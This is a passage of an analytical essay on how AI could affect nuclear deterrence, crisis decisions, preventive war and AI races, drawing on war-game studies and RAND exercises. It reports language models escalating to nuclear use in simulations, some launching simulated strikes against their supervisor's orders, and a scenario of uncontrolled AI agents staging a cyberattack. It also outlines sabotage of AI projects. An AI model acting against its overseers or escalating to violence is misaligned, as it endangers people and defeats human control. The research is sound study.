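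Geist's argument is persuasive for large countries, but it depends on decoys staying cheap. A wooden truck may fool a camera, but it doesn't give off heat like a running engine or reflect radar like a missile. As attackers combine more kinds of sensor, convincing decoys become more expensive. The defender also can't be sure which decoys work, because a rival that had learned to identify them would keep that secret.

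In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. An attacker would need near-perfect success against several kinds of weapon, on the first attempt, using systems it could not have fully tested. Even a small chance of failure could put several cities at risk. They still think AI could make the world more dangerous, because states that fear for their arsenals may respond in risky ways.

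Winter-Levy and Lalwani seem right about the balance between the largest nuclear powers. Their argument applies less well to a country like North Korea, which has few weapons and a small territory to hide them in. Ludvik similarly expects great powers to keep their forces survivable if they are willing to pay for it, and notes that small arsenals have always been vulnerable. But he points out that no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a much stronger enemy ended in a disarming strike. He attributes this mainly to the weaker side's conventional forces, and also to alliances, norms and geography.

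### Believing in vulnerability

An attacker has to be nearly certain that a disarming strike would work, so uncertainty discourages an attack. The same uncertainty can alarm a defender, who may worry about even a small chance of losing everything. Geist and his colleague Andrew Lohn raised this problem in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND report based on workshops with experts. They argued, much as Mitre later did, that rivals' beliefs about AI matter at least as much as its actual abilities. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes how faster analysis of more data might undermine a country's confidence in its own nuclear forces.

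Such a country could build more weapons. For an average of 20 launchers to survive, it needs 400 if it expects to lose 95 per cent of its launchers, and 2,000 if it expects to lose 99 per cent. Its rival may then add warheads to target the new launchers. Lieber and Press think this sort of arms race is nearly inevitable, because the sensors and accurate weapons that threaten nuclear forces are also the basis of modern conventional warfare, and the United States will keep improving them anyway.

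The country could also prepare to launch before an attack arrived, which is quicker and cheaper than building hundreds of launchers. *Against racing to AGI* argues that nuclear powers worried about a disarming strike would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese writing is the best available evidence that such beliefs are spreading. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by military and civilian researchers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that the researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears the United States could attack as soon as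 a weapon left its hiding place or began to move. American access to the most advanced chips adds to the concern.

In the scenario that attracted the most attention, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing suggested that AI and other technologies could cut the time Americans take to make a nuclear decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Mobile launchers would then have less time to move before the Americans fired. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher covers 10 to 20 kilometres in 15 to 30 minutes but only one in 90 seconds. However, the missile's flight time would stay the same, so the launcher would still have time to move after the Americans fired.

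The review documents fears and possible futures. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the review doesn't show AI can already locate China's missiles, especially mobile or concealed ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Researchers may also have reasons to emphasise a threat, such as winning funding for their own projects.

Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, who argued that AI could upset the nuclear balance merely by making retaliation less credible. They said that better reconnaissance had made China and Russia more afraid that the United States could track their mobile launchers. Defenders could attack the sensors, use AI to generate false data or deceive the enemy in other ways. But Chen and Zhu thought that these measures might cause misjudgements, and that leaders could end up having to choose between attacking too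 early and losing the war.

The same report was also optimistic in places. It said better reconnaissance could give leaders of rival states that distrust each other more reliable information about what the other side is doing. It suggested that states could protect their ability to retaliate by strengthening silos, and that AI could help inspectors verify disarmament. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University similarly argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce the risk of a mistake.

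Saalman points out that Chinese analyses draw on Western writing and on American technical advances. Chinese researchers who worry about their launchers may partly be repeating what they have read in American journals, so their agreement with Lieber and Press is not independent evidence that the launchers are vulnerable. Still, an American argument about what technology might do can lead China to prepare for it, and American planners may then treat those preparations as a new threat.

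It is hard to say how much AI has influenced what China has built. Forecasts put its arsenal at about 1,000 warheads by 2030, and La Nouvelle Tribune reports that fear of American AI could make Beijing less willing to accept limits. But udn says Xi Jinping began expanding China's nuclear forces about ten years ago, to ensure enough missiles would survive a first strike. American sensors, accurate missiles and missile defences gave him reasons to do that before AI could do much of the work of finding and disarming nuclear forces.

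## Faster decisions in a crisis

A government that plans to launch its missiles before an attack arrives has little time to find out whether the attack is real. It has about half an hour if the enemy's missiles come from another continent, and perhaps ten minutes if they come from a submarine near the coast.

People have to work through several steps between the first sensor reading and a launch. AI could save time at each step, but it could also add mistakes.

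| Step | How AI could save time | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Searching satellite and radar data as it arrives | Developers have to train it on simulated attacks |
| Warning | Comparing several sensors within seconds | A hacker could feed it false signals |
| Assessment | Summarising thousands of reports about the enemy | It could repeat the bias of whoever chose the reports |
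| Advice | Drafting and comparing possible responses | It could recommend escalation too readily |
| Order | Sending instructions to many crews at once | Leaders would have less time to cancel a mistaken order |

The time saved could make a crisis safer. Suppose missiles will land in 30 minutes, and a government needs five minutes to confirm the warning, five to prepare options and five to send an order. That leaves the leader 15 minutes to decide. If AI cut the first two steps to a minute each, the leader would have 23 minutes. But if the enemy then moved its missiles close enough to arrive in 15 minutes, the leader would have only eight.

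Computers have already made threat assessments less accurate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Soviet program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American nuclear attack. Officials fed it mostly information that fitted their belief that the United States was aggressive, so it tended to confirm that belief. This contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. A modern AI could read far more reports than VRYAN, but it would have the same problem if officials gave it a biased selection of reports.

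### What a person added in 1983

A few weeks before that exercise, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

Petrov later explained that he would have expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. A standard formula shows how much that knowledge could matter:

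odds of an attack after an alarm = odds before it × (chance of the alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of the alarm if there isn't)

Suppose Oko always detected an attack and gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack might be one in 100,000, an alarm would raise it to only about 1 per cent. On a very tense night, when the chance was already 1 per cent, an alarm would raise it to about 91 per cent. But suppose the alarm on the tense night showed five missiles. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin that way, while nearly all false alarms would look like that, the chance of an attack would be about 9 per cent.

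A program could do this calculation too, if its designers had thought to include the number of missiles. Petrov used a fact that wasn't factored into Oko's warning. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, or waited a few minutes for ground radar to confirm it.

### Why rivals copy each other's speed

Pressure for speed could also come from conventional war. Suppose two armies each need an hour to notice a change on the battlefield and respond. If one uses AI to cut this to ten minutes, it can act six times before the other responds once, so the slower army has a strong reason to copy it. Once both take ten minutes, the advantage is gone, and each army has a sixth of the time it used to have to notice a mistake.

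In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, writes that this could make a country fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch them on warning of an attack, or let officers launch them without asking the leader. The Chinese researchers' 90-second scenario reflects a similar fear of American speed.

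In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Prices soon recovered, partly because an exchange automatically paused trading in an important contract for five seconds. If two armies' automated systems reacted to each other in this way, no higher authority could pause both at once.

### Language models in war games

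Researchers have used simulated crises to find out what AI might do or recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one language model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The copies chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

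All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and they tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear attacks made up only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, but the countries took so many actions that this averaged 1.2 attacks per game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

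These models are now very old, and nobody would put the untrained version in charge of anything, but the problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues' (2025) tests of 12 of them. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk.

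In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play a more elaborate game. Two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

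In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

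The last column overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. To simulate accidents, the game gave each nuclear move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme than the model had chosen, and revealed the change only to the side that made the move. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks began as lesser moves that this rule escalated, whereas Gemini chose its all-out attack.

Accidents like these become likely when leaders make many risky moves. If two sides each make ten moves, each with a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). In Payne's tournament, 86 per cent of games had at least one accident.

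No model made a concession, although the game offered eight kinds, from a small gesture to complete surrender. Models did sometimes reduce their level of violence, but after one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

### What invented stakes can show

The game's rules could explain much of this behaviour. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths didn't affect who won. A model could win with an all-out attack if its rival didn't launch one on the same turn. A human player trying to win might also have escalated, and neither the human nor the model would have had family in a target city.

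The rules also make it hard to test one of Payne's explanations, that the models lack the horror of nuclear weapons that restrains people. A fair comparison would put people in the same game. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. But people use nuclear weapons in war games too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite games played by officers, officials and academics in which teams could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

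So none of these percentages can be used to estimate how often AI would start a real war. The games are better evidence of how a model's behaviour changes with its instructions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure how much of the change the deadlines caused. Even so, an army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was in the games with them.

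### Threats that leaders cannot take back

A government might give a computer control over nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. In the same way, a threat to use nuclear weapons might be more believable if a computer would carry it out automatically.

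The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. By most accounts, once someone switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and couldn't contact the country's leaders, it gave officers in a protected bunker the authority to launch, so a person still had to act. Historians disagree about whether the system was ever fully in service.

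To test whether automation makes threats more effective, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, then saw a randomly chosen Russian threat warning NATO countries not to help. Some threats were vague, while others explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons, which either people or an automated system would launch.

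Participants found explicit nuclear threats more believable than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three surveys gave some evidence that automation made an explicit threat more believable or more effective, but the results were "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental launch, while members of parliament did not. The public also reacted to automated threats by favouring more military spending and opposing nuclear disarmament, so a country that made such a threat might face a better-armed opponent later.

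A survey can show how people judge a threat when they have time to think and nothing to lose, but not that a prime minister would give in. The threat would also be harder to prove in reality than on paper. In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other's steering wheel fly out of the window, but a rival can't see whether a computer has a hidden off switch.

### Forged evidence

A leader could also act on false information that someone has planted. In November 2008, while gunmen were attacking Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister reached Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. India said its minister had made no such call.

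That hoax needed a good impersonator who could talk his way past the president's staff. AI can now copy a voice from a short recording, and could produce matching documents, satellite images and news reports. The persuasion experiments suggest that people are already poor at noticing false claims in a fluent conversation. A leader with ten minutes to decide also has little time to check, so a forger who wanted to start a war might need to fool only one government for a few minutes.

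The best protection is probably a separate source that the forger doesn't control. In November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters displayed a huge Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers contacted the warning sites directly and learned that their sensors had detected nothing. An AI that combined the data from every sensor into one picture would save time, but it could remove this protection if officers no longer checked the individual readings.

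Leaders who expect forgeries may also dismiss genuine messages. If a country launched a missile by accident, its president would want to tell the target country's president immediately. That president would have to decide whether the voice on the line was real and whether the launch was really an accident. A hotline set up in advance would help confirm who was calling, but not whether they were telling the truth.

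### Trusting the machine too much

A person can supervise an AI without really checking it. Horowitz calls this danger automation bias, and cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid for a monitoring task did worse than those who had no aid. They missed problems the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

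Soldiers have made similar mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly planes because they trusted the system's identification of aircraft too much.

This bias can cancel much of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a warning system is wrong in 10 per cent of alarms, and an officer who distrusts it catches 80 per cent of the errors. Then 2 per cent of alarms lead to a mistake. A new system is wrong in only 2 per cent of alarms, but the officer has come to trust it and catches just 10 per cent of its errors. The rate of mistakes is 1.8 per cent, almost the same as before, although the new system makes only a fifth as many errors.

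An AI that gives advice may be harder to supervise than one that identifies missiles. An officer can check a missile alarm against radar, but no instrument shows whether an enemy is bluffing. The AI's written reasons may also be persuasive but wrong. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to winning and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

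### Caution and better information

Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that armed forces will behave foolishly. Armed forces want their weapons to work, test them before using them and dislike giving up control. Leaders also want to keep their options open in a crisis, so they have a reason to avoid the automatic threats that he and Schwartz studied. Nuclear plans already allow for the possibility of losing a conventional war quickly.

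He expects AI's effect to change as people gain experience with it. At first, excitement leads them to trust it too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little, even as it improves. Eventually their trust matches what it can do. As an example of the middle period, he cites a survey of soldiers who preferred air support from a crewed aircraft to the same support from a drone.

If AI could recognise false alarms faster than people can, a military that trusted it too little to use it would keep making avoidable mistakes. A system that gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000 does so about once every three years. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would be one about every 27 years, and far fewer nights would depend on someone like Petrov. But the officer on duty would have less practice in doubting the system and more reason to believe it.

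Horowitz admits there is too little evidence to say which effect will be stronger. His argument is persuasive about launch decisions, where a mistake would be so terrible that almost every military will be cautious. It is weaker about assessment and advice, because officials can start using a chatbot to summarise reports without anyone deciding to automate nuclear command, just as doctors adopted ChatGPT before their hospitals did. Officers may also never settle on how much to trust these models if developers replace them every few months, because they will have to learn each new model's weaknesses from scratch.

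Some countries will probably be more cautious than others. Horowitz expects a state that is confident it could retaliate to take fewer risks with AI. A state that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. Autocrats who distrust their own officers may also want fewer people involved in a launch. So if AI makes a country's missiles easier to find, it may also make that country more willing to let machines help decide when to fire them.

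### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already made a similar commitment in 2022. Horowitz also mentions that 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in December 2025, but its resolutions don't bind governments.

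The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the earlier steps in a crisis. A president could keep full control of that decision while AI detected the attack, judged it to be real and recommended a response. The American government's 2022 nuclear policy went further, promising human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. But that promise could cover almost all of the actions that inform the president or very few, depending on which ones officials consider critical. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the United States also plans to bring nuclear command and communications into a wider military network that uses AI to analyse incoming information.

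Promises about AI are hard to check. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz say inspectors have no comparable way to establish what an AI will do. Even if they had one, few governments would let a rival examine the software in their warning systems.

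Horowitz suggests starting with something easier, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set up procedures to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships. Countries could tell each other where they are using autonomous military systems and explain quickly when one malfunctions, without having to reveal how the systems work. But during a crisis, a government would still have to decide whether to believe a rival who said an attack was a software error.

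## Shifting power and the motive to attack first

Governments also have to decide whether to believe a rival's promises. Suppose a country about to take the lead in AI promises never to use its new strength against a rival. The promise may be sincere, but the country's leaders could change, and nobody could force it to keep its word. The rival might then attack while it still has a good chance of winning, before the new technology exists.

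Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war damages both sides, there should nearly always be some bargain that both would prefer. One reason states fight anyway is that a rising state can't bind itself to honour the bargain later. The declining state may fear the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war.

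### When peace offers too little

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1 today and 5 over the rest of the future, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A has a 0.5 chance of winning now, but expects only a 0.2 chance once B has its new technology. A war would reduce A's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happened.

fighting now = 0.5 × 6 − 0.1 = 2.9

peace = 1 + (0.2 × 5 − 0.1) = 1.9

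The figure for peace is the most A could get without fighting. B can give up everything at stake today, which is worth 1 to A, but later B only has to offer what A could get by fighting then, which is 0.9. A attacks because fighting now is worth more to it than those two amounts combined.

Both states would have done better to share everything equally, which would have given each of them 3 instead of the 2.9 from a war that cost each 0.1. But even if A took everything today, B would have to hand over another 2 later, when it would have no reason to give more than 0.9.

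Small changes to the example can remove the motive to attack.

| Change to the example | A's value from fighting now | A's value from peace |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| A's chance falls only to 0.45 | 2.9 | 3.15 |
| A's chance falls to 0.2 in five equal yearly steps | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| A gives B's technology a 30% chance of working | 2.9 | 2.95 |
| War costs A 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the row with yearly steps, the future consists of five years worth 1 each. B can make A a new offer every year, and A never loses enough in one year to make fighting worthwhile.

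Mitre warned that a mistaken belief could start a war, and the row about B's technology shows how. A attacks if it believes the technology has more than a one in three chance of working, even if it would in fact fail.

Raising the cost of war does not necessarily make A prefer peace, because it also makes A's threat to fight later less believable. If war cost A 1 instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth 2 to A and peace only 1. A prefers peace only if war costs it more than 2, a third of everything at stake. A nuclear war would almost certainly cost more than that, which is a good reason to doubt that one nuclear power would openly attack another over AI.

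The slow steps in making weapons would also spread out any shift in power, and a state with a survivable nuclear arsenal keeps much of its bargaining strength even if its rival has better AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon himself has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. The paper adds that AI might help states monitor agreements or make binding commitments, which would address the problem directly.

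AI could also cause war in another way Fearon describes, in which each side has private information and overestimates its chances. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its forces, so both sides could expect to win.

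### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project could damage the project without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on the threat of such sabotage. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company, at the time.

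They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, because the rival could use a controlled one to dominate everyone else, and an uncontrolled one could endanger everyone. Each power would therefore rather disable the other's project than wait. Because each knows this about the other, neither tries to build superintelligence alone.

Although the strategy is about superintelligence, the motive for sabotage could arise when AI is still close to human level. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research as well as the world's best scientists and 100 times as fast. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival that waited for superintelligence before acting might be too late.

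The proposed attacks escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying, then secretly tamper with training data or make the project's chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Moving a data centre underground wouldn't solve the owner's problem, because construction could take three to five times as long, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

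### Would the threat work?

A rival has to notice a dangerous project in time to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, since spying on most AI companies takes only an unknown flaw in employees' phones or in the messaging program Slack. But a spy who reads the messages may still not know what a model can do, which the developers themselves often struggle to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI inspector might examine the code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, so the owner wouldn't have to reveal its secrets. They admit this is speculative.

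States also need to agree on what would justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence has an unusually clear line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. The authors worry most about fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's research by people with AI assistance, but there is no obvious point where one becomes the other. When the success rate of OpenAI's agents on short research tasks doubled in 2026, a rival would have found it hard to say at what point in that rise a cyberattack was justified. The authors want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance, but they call setting thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no final solution.

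It is also unclear how much sabotage can achieve. The main precedent cited is Stuxnet, a computer worm that secretly destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. An AI project might recover even faster if it had kept a copy of its model elsewhere.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotage might only delay progress in the longer term, because better chips and training methods would keep reducing the computing power a project needs, and developers might learn to spread training over many sites. Defenders could also use AI to fix security flaws and watch for intruders. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that training is so unpredictable that engineers may not realise anyone has interfered. They also don't intend the standoff to last for decades,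 and hope it would give states time to agree on inspections.

If secret sabotage stopped working, missile strikes might be the only way left for a state to stop a rival's AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state bombing a data centre because it wrongly believes that a rival is training a powerful AI there. Such mistakes are easy to make when a state has many sites to watch. If it monitors 20 harmless data centres and has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging each, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The threat of attack also works only if the project's leaders know about it and believe it.

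Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, developing better cyberattacks so that states don't need missiles, and making sure that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. These measures would save lives in an attack and make mistakes rarer, but they don't settle how a nuclear-armed government should react when missiles land on its territory.

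The proposal therefore has a serious weakness. The threat of secret sabotage is believable because sabotage is cheap and easy to deny, but it may not delay a determined country for long. Bombing would do more damage, but the target would have good reason to doubt that its rival would risk nuclear war over a data centre.

Sabotage could still be common even if it doesn't deter anyone. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a game. In the simplest version, each side sabotages the other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. This result depends on the assumed payoffs and applies to a game played only once, whereas real governments deal with each other for decades.

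### Is it safer if one side leads?

Some people think the safest course is for one country to get far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely. With a comfortable lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage to work on safety, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A lead of only a few weeks would leave no time to slow down.

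The commitment problem partly supports this view. Suppose A's chance of winning is already only 0.2 and will fall to 0.15. Fighting now is worth 1.1 to A and peace is worth up to 1.65, so A has no reason to attack. A long-settled lead can therefore be peaceful, but the dangerous time is when a country is pulling ahead, and a country following Aschenbrenner's plan would have to get through that period first.

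Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would let this happen without launching a preventive war, and would then either accept American rules or lose a confrontation without doing the United States more harm than it could bear. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but they reply that an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. They also think Washington might not use its lead to work on safety. They find that the Trump administration, which wants global dominance in AI, has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intended.

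They warn that a country in a race could lose it or provoke a war, and that people could lose control of the AI. They expect the pressure to win to leave less time and money for safety research and to make joint research harder. It could also let the least cautious developer set the pace. The loss of control they describe mostly concerns superintelligence, but the danger of war could come earlier, because it depends on what governments expect.

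The case for racing resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. *Against racing to AGI* compares its own view of the payoffs with that of people who support a race. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

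| What happens | Payoff to one state, according to supporters | Payoff according to *Against racing to AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to both sides racing because haste would increase several risks, including nuclear war, misuse of AI and AI escaping control. Laws and international agreements take time, and much safety research is useful only if developers can stop when a test shows that their model is dangerous.

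They lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. To do that, a country might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals can stay close by stealing its models. They judge that AI companies are far from being able to keep out a powerful state's spies. Theft could also reduce the motive for war. In the example with states A and B, if stolen models let A recover two-thirds of its expected loss, its chance of winning would fall only to 0.4, and peace would be worth as much as fighting.

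However, the paper's payoffs still favour racing if a state can't influence its rival. Racing has the same payoff as restraint if the rival holds back, and a higher one if the rival races. So the argument depends on one side's restraint making the other's more likely. Suppose the rival would race with 90 per cent probability if this state raced, but only 30 per cent if it didn't. The average payoff would then be 1.2 for racing and 2.1 for restraint. If the probability were 30 per cent either way, racing would average 2.4 and restraint still 2.1. These averages are only illustrative, because the paper's numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

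They think such influence is realistic because a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race too, and they expect deterrence and cooperation to discourage a rival from racing. It therefore matters whether China is already racing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also doubted that Washington had consistently behaved as if it were in a race, since it had let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. But a secret programme would leave few public signs. President Trump has also written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and such American talk of a race could convince Beijing that it needs a programme of its own.

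Rendall and his colleagues suggest that even rivals could share safety research, because neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method for making AI follow instructions may also make it more useful to an army, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

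### What RAND's exercises found

RAND has tested how people might respond to such a crisis in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, chosen for their experience and knowledge. In many of the exercises, participants play senior members of the American National Security Council and must recommend a course of action to the president.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise. In the exercise, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on developing AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for help.

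Participants' advice depended on what they thought being first would bring. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants also had to judge whether to believe the company's technical claims and China's timetable, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a lead would last.

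Participants considered steps that might destabilise relations with China, and how seriously they considered them depended on how large an advantage they expected. This fits the commitment problem well. If two advisers read the same intelligence but disagree about what AGI is, one may recommend talks and the other sabotage.

In another exercise, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that over four runs, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. This complicates deterrence that relies on secret sabotage, because a government might treat its own AI's misbehaviour as a Chinese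 attack, or mistake a Chinese attack for a software fault and not be deterred.

These exercises are a better guide to what officials would argue about than to what they would do. The scenarios described a sudden crisis, so participants may have taken drastic options more seriously than they would if AI advanced gradually. Nobody played China's leaders and decided how they would respond, and no participant had to live with the consequences.

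### Three nuclear programmes

States have faced the same choice when a rival was about to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to attack first, and Bertrand Russell, a philosopher better known for opposing war, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war. American governments rejected the idea. They had only a few dozen bombs in 1948, and military planners doubted that bombing would stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. The government also believed it had more time to decide than it did, because American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test.

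In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about cooperating against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked the Chinese sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them.

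Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, in 1981, before it had started operating. Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that this effort had gone much further than foreign governments had realised. The Israeli attack removed one route to a bomb, but it may also have made Iraq more determined to find another.

States attacked only one of these three programmes before it produced a weapon. Three famous cases are too few to estimate how often states attack, but later attacks fit the same pattern. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The targets were much weaker than the Soviet Union or China, and none had nuclear weapons. China and the United States can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the record suggests that neither would openly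 attack the other's data centres.

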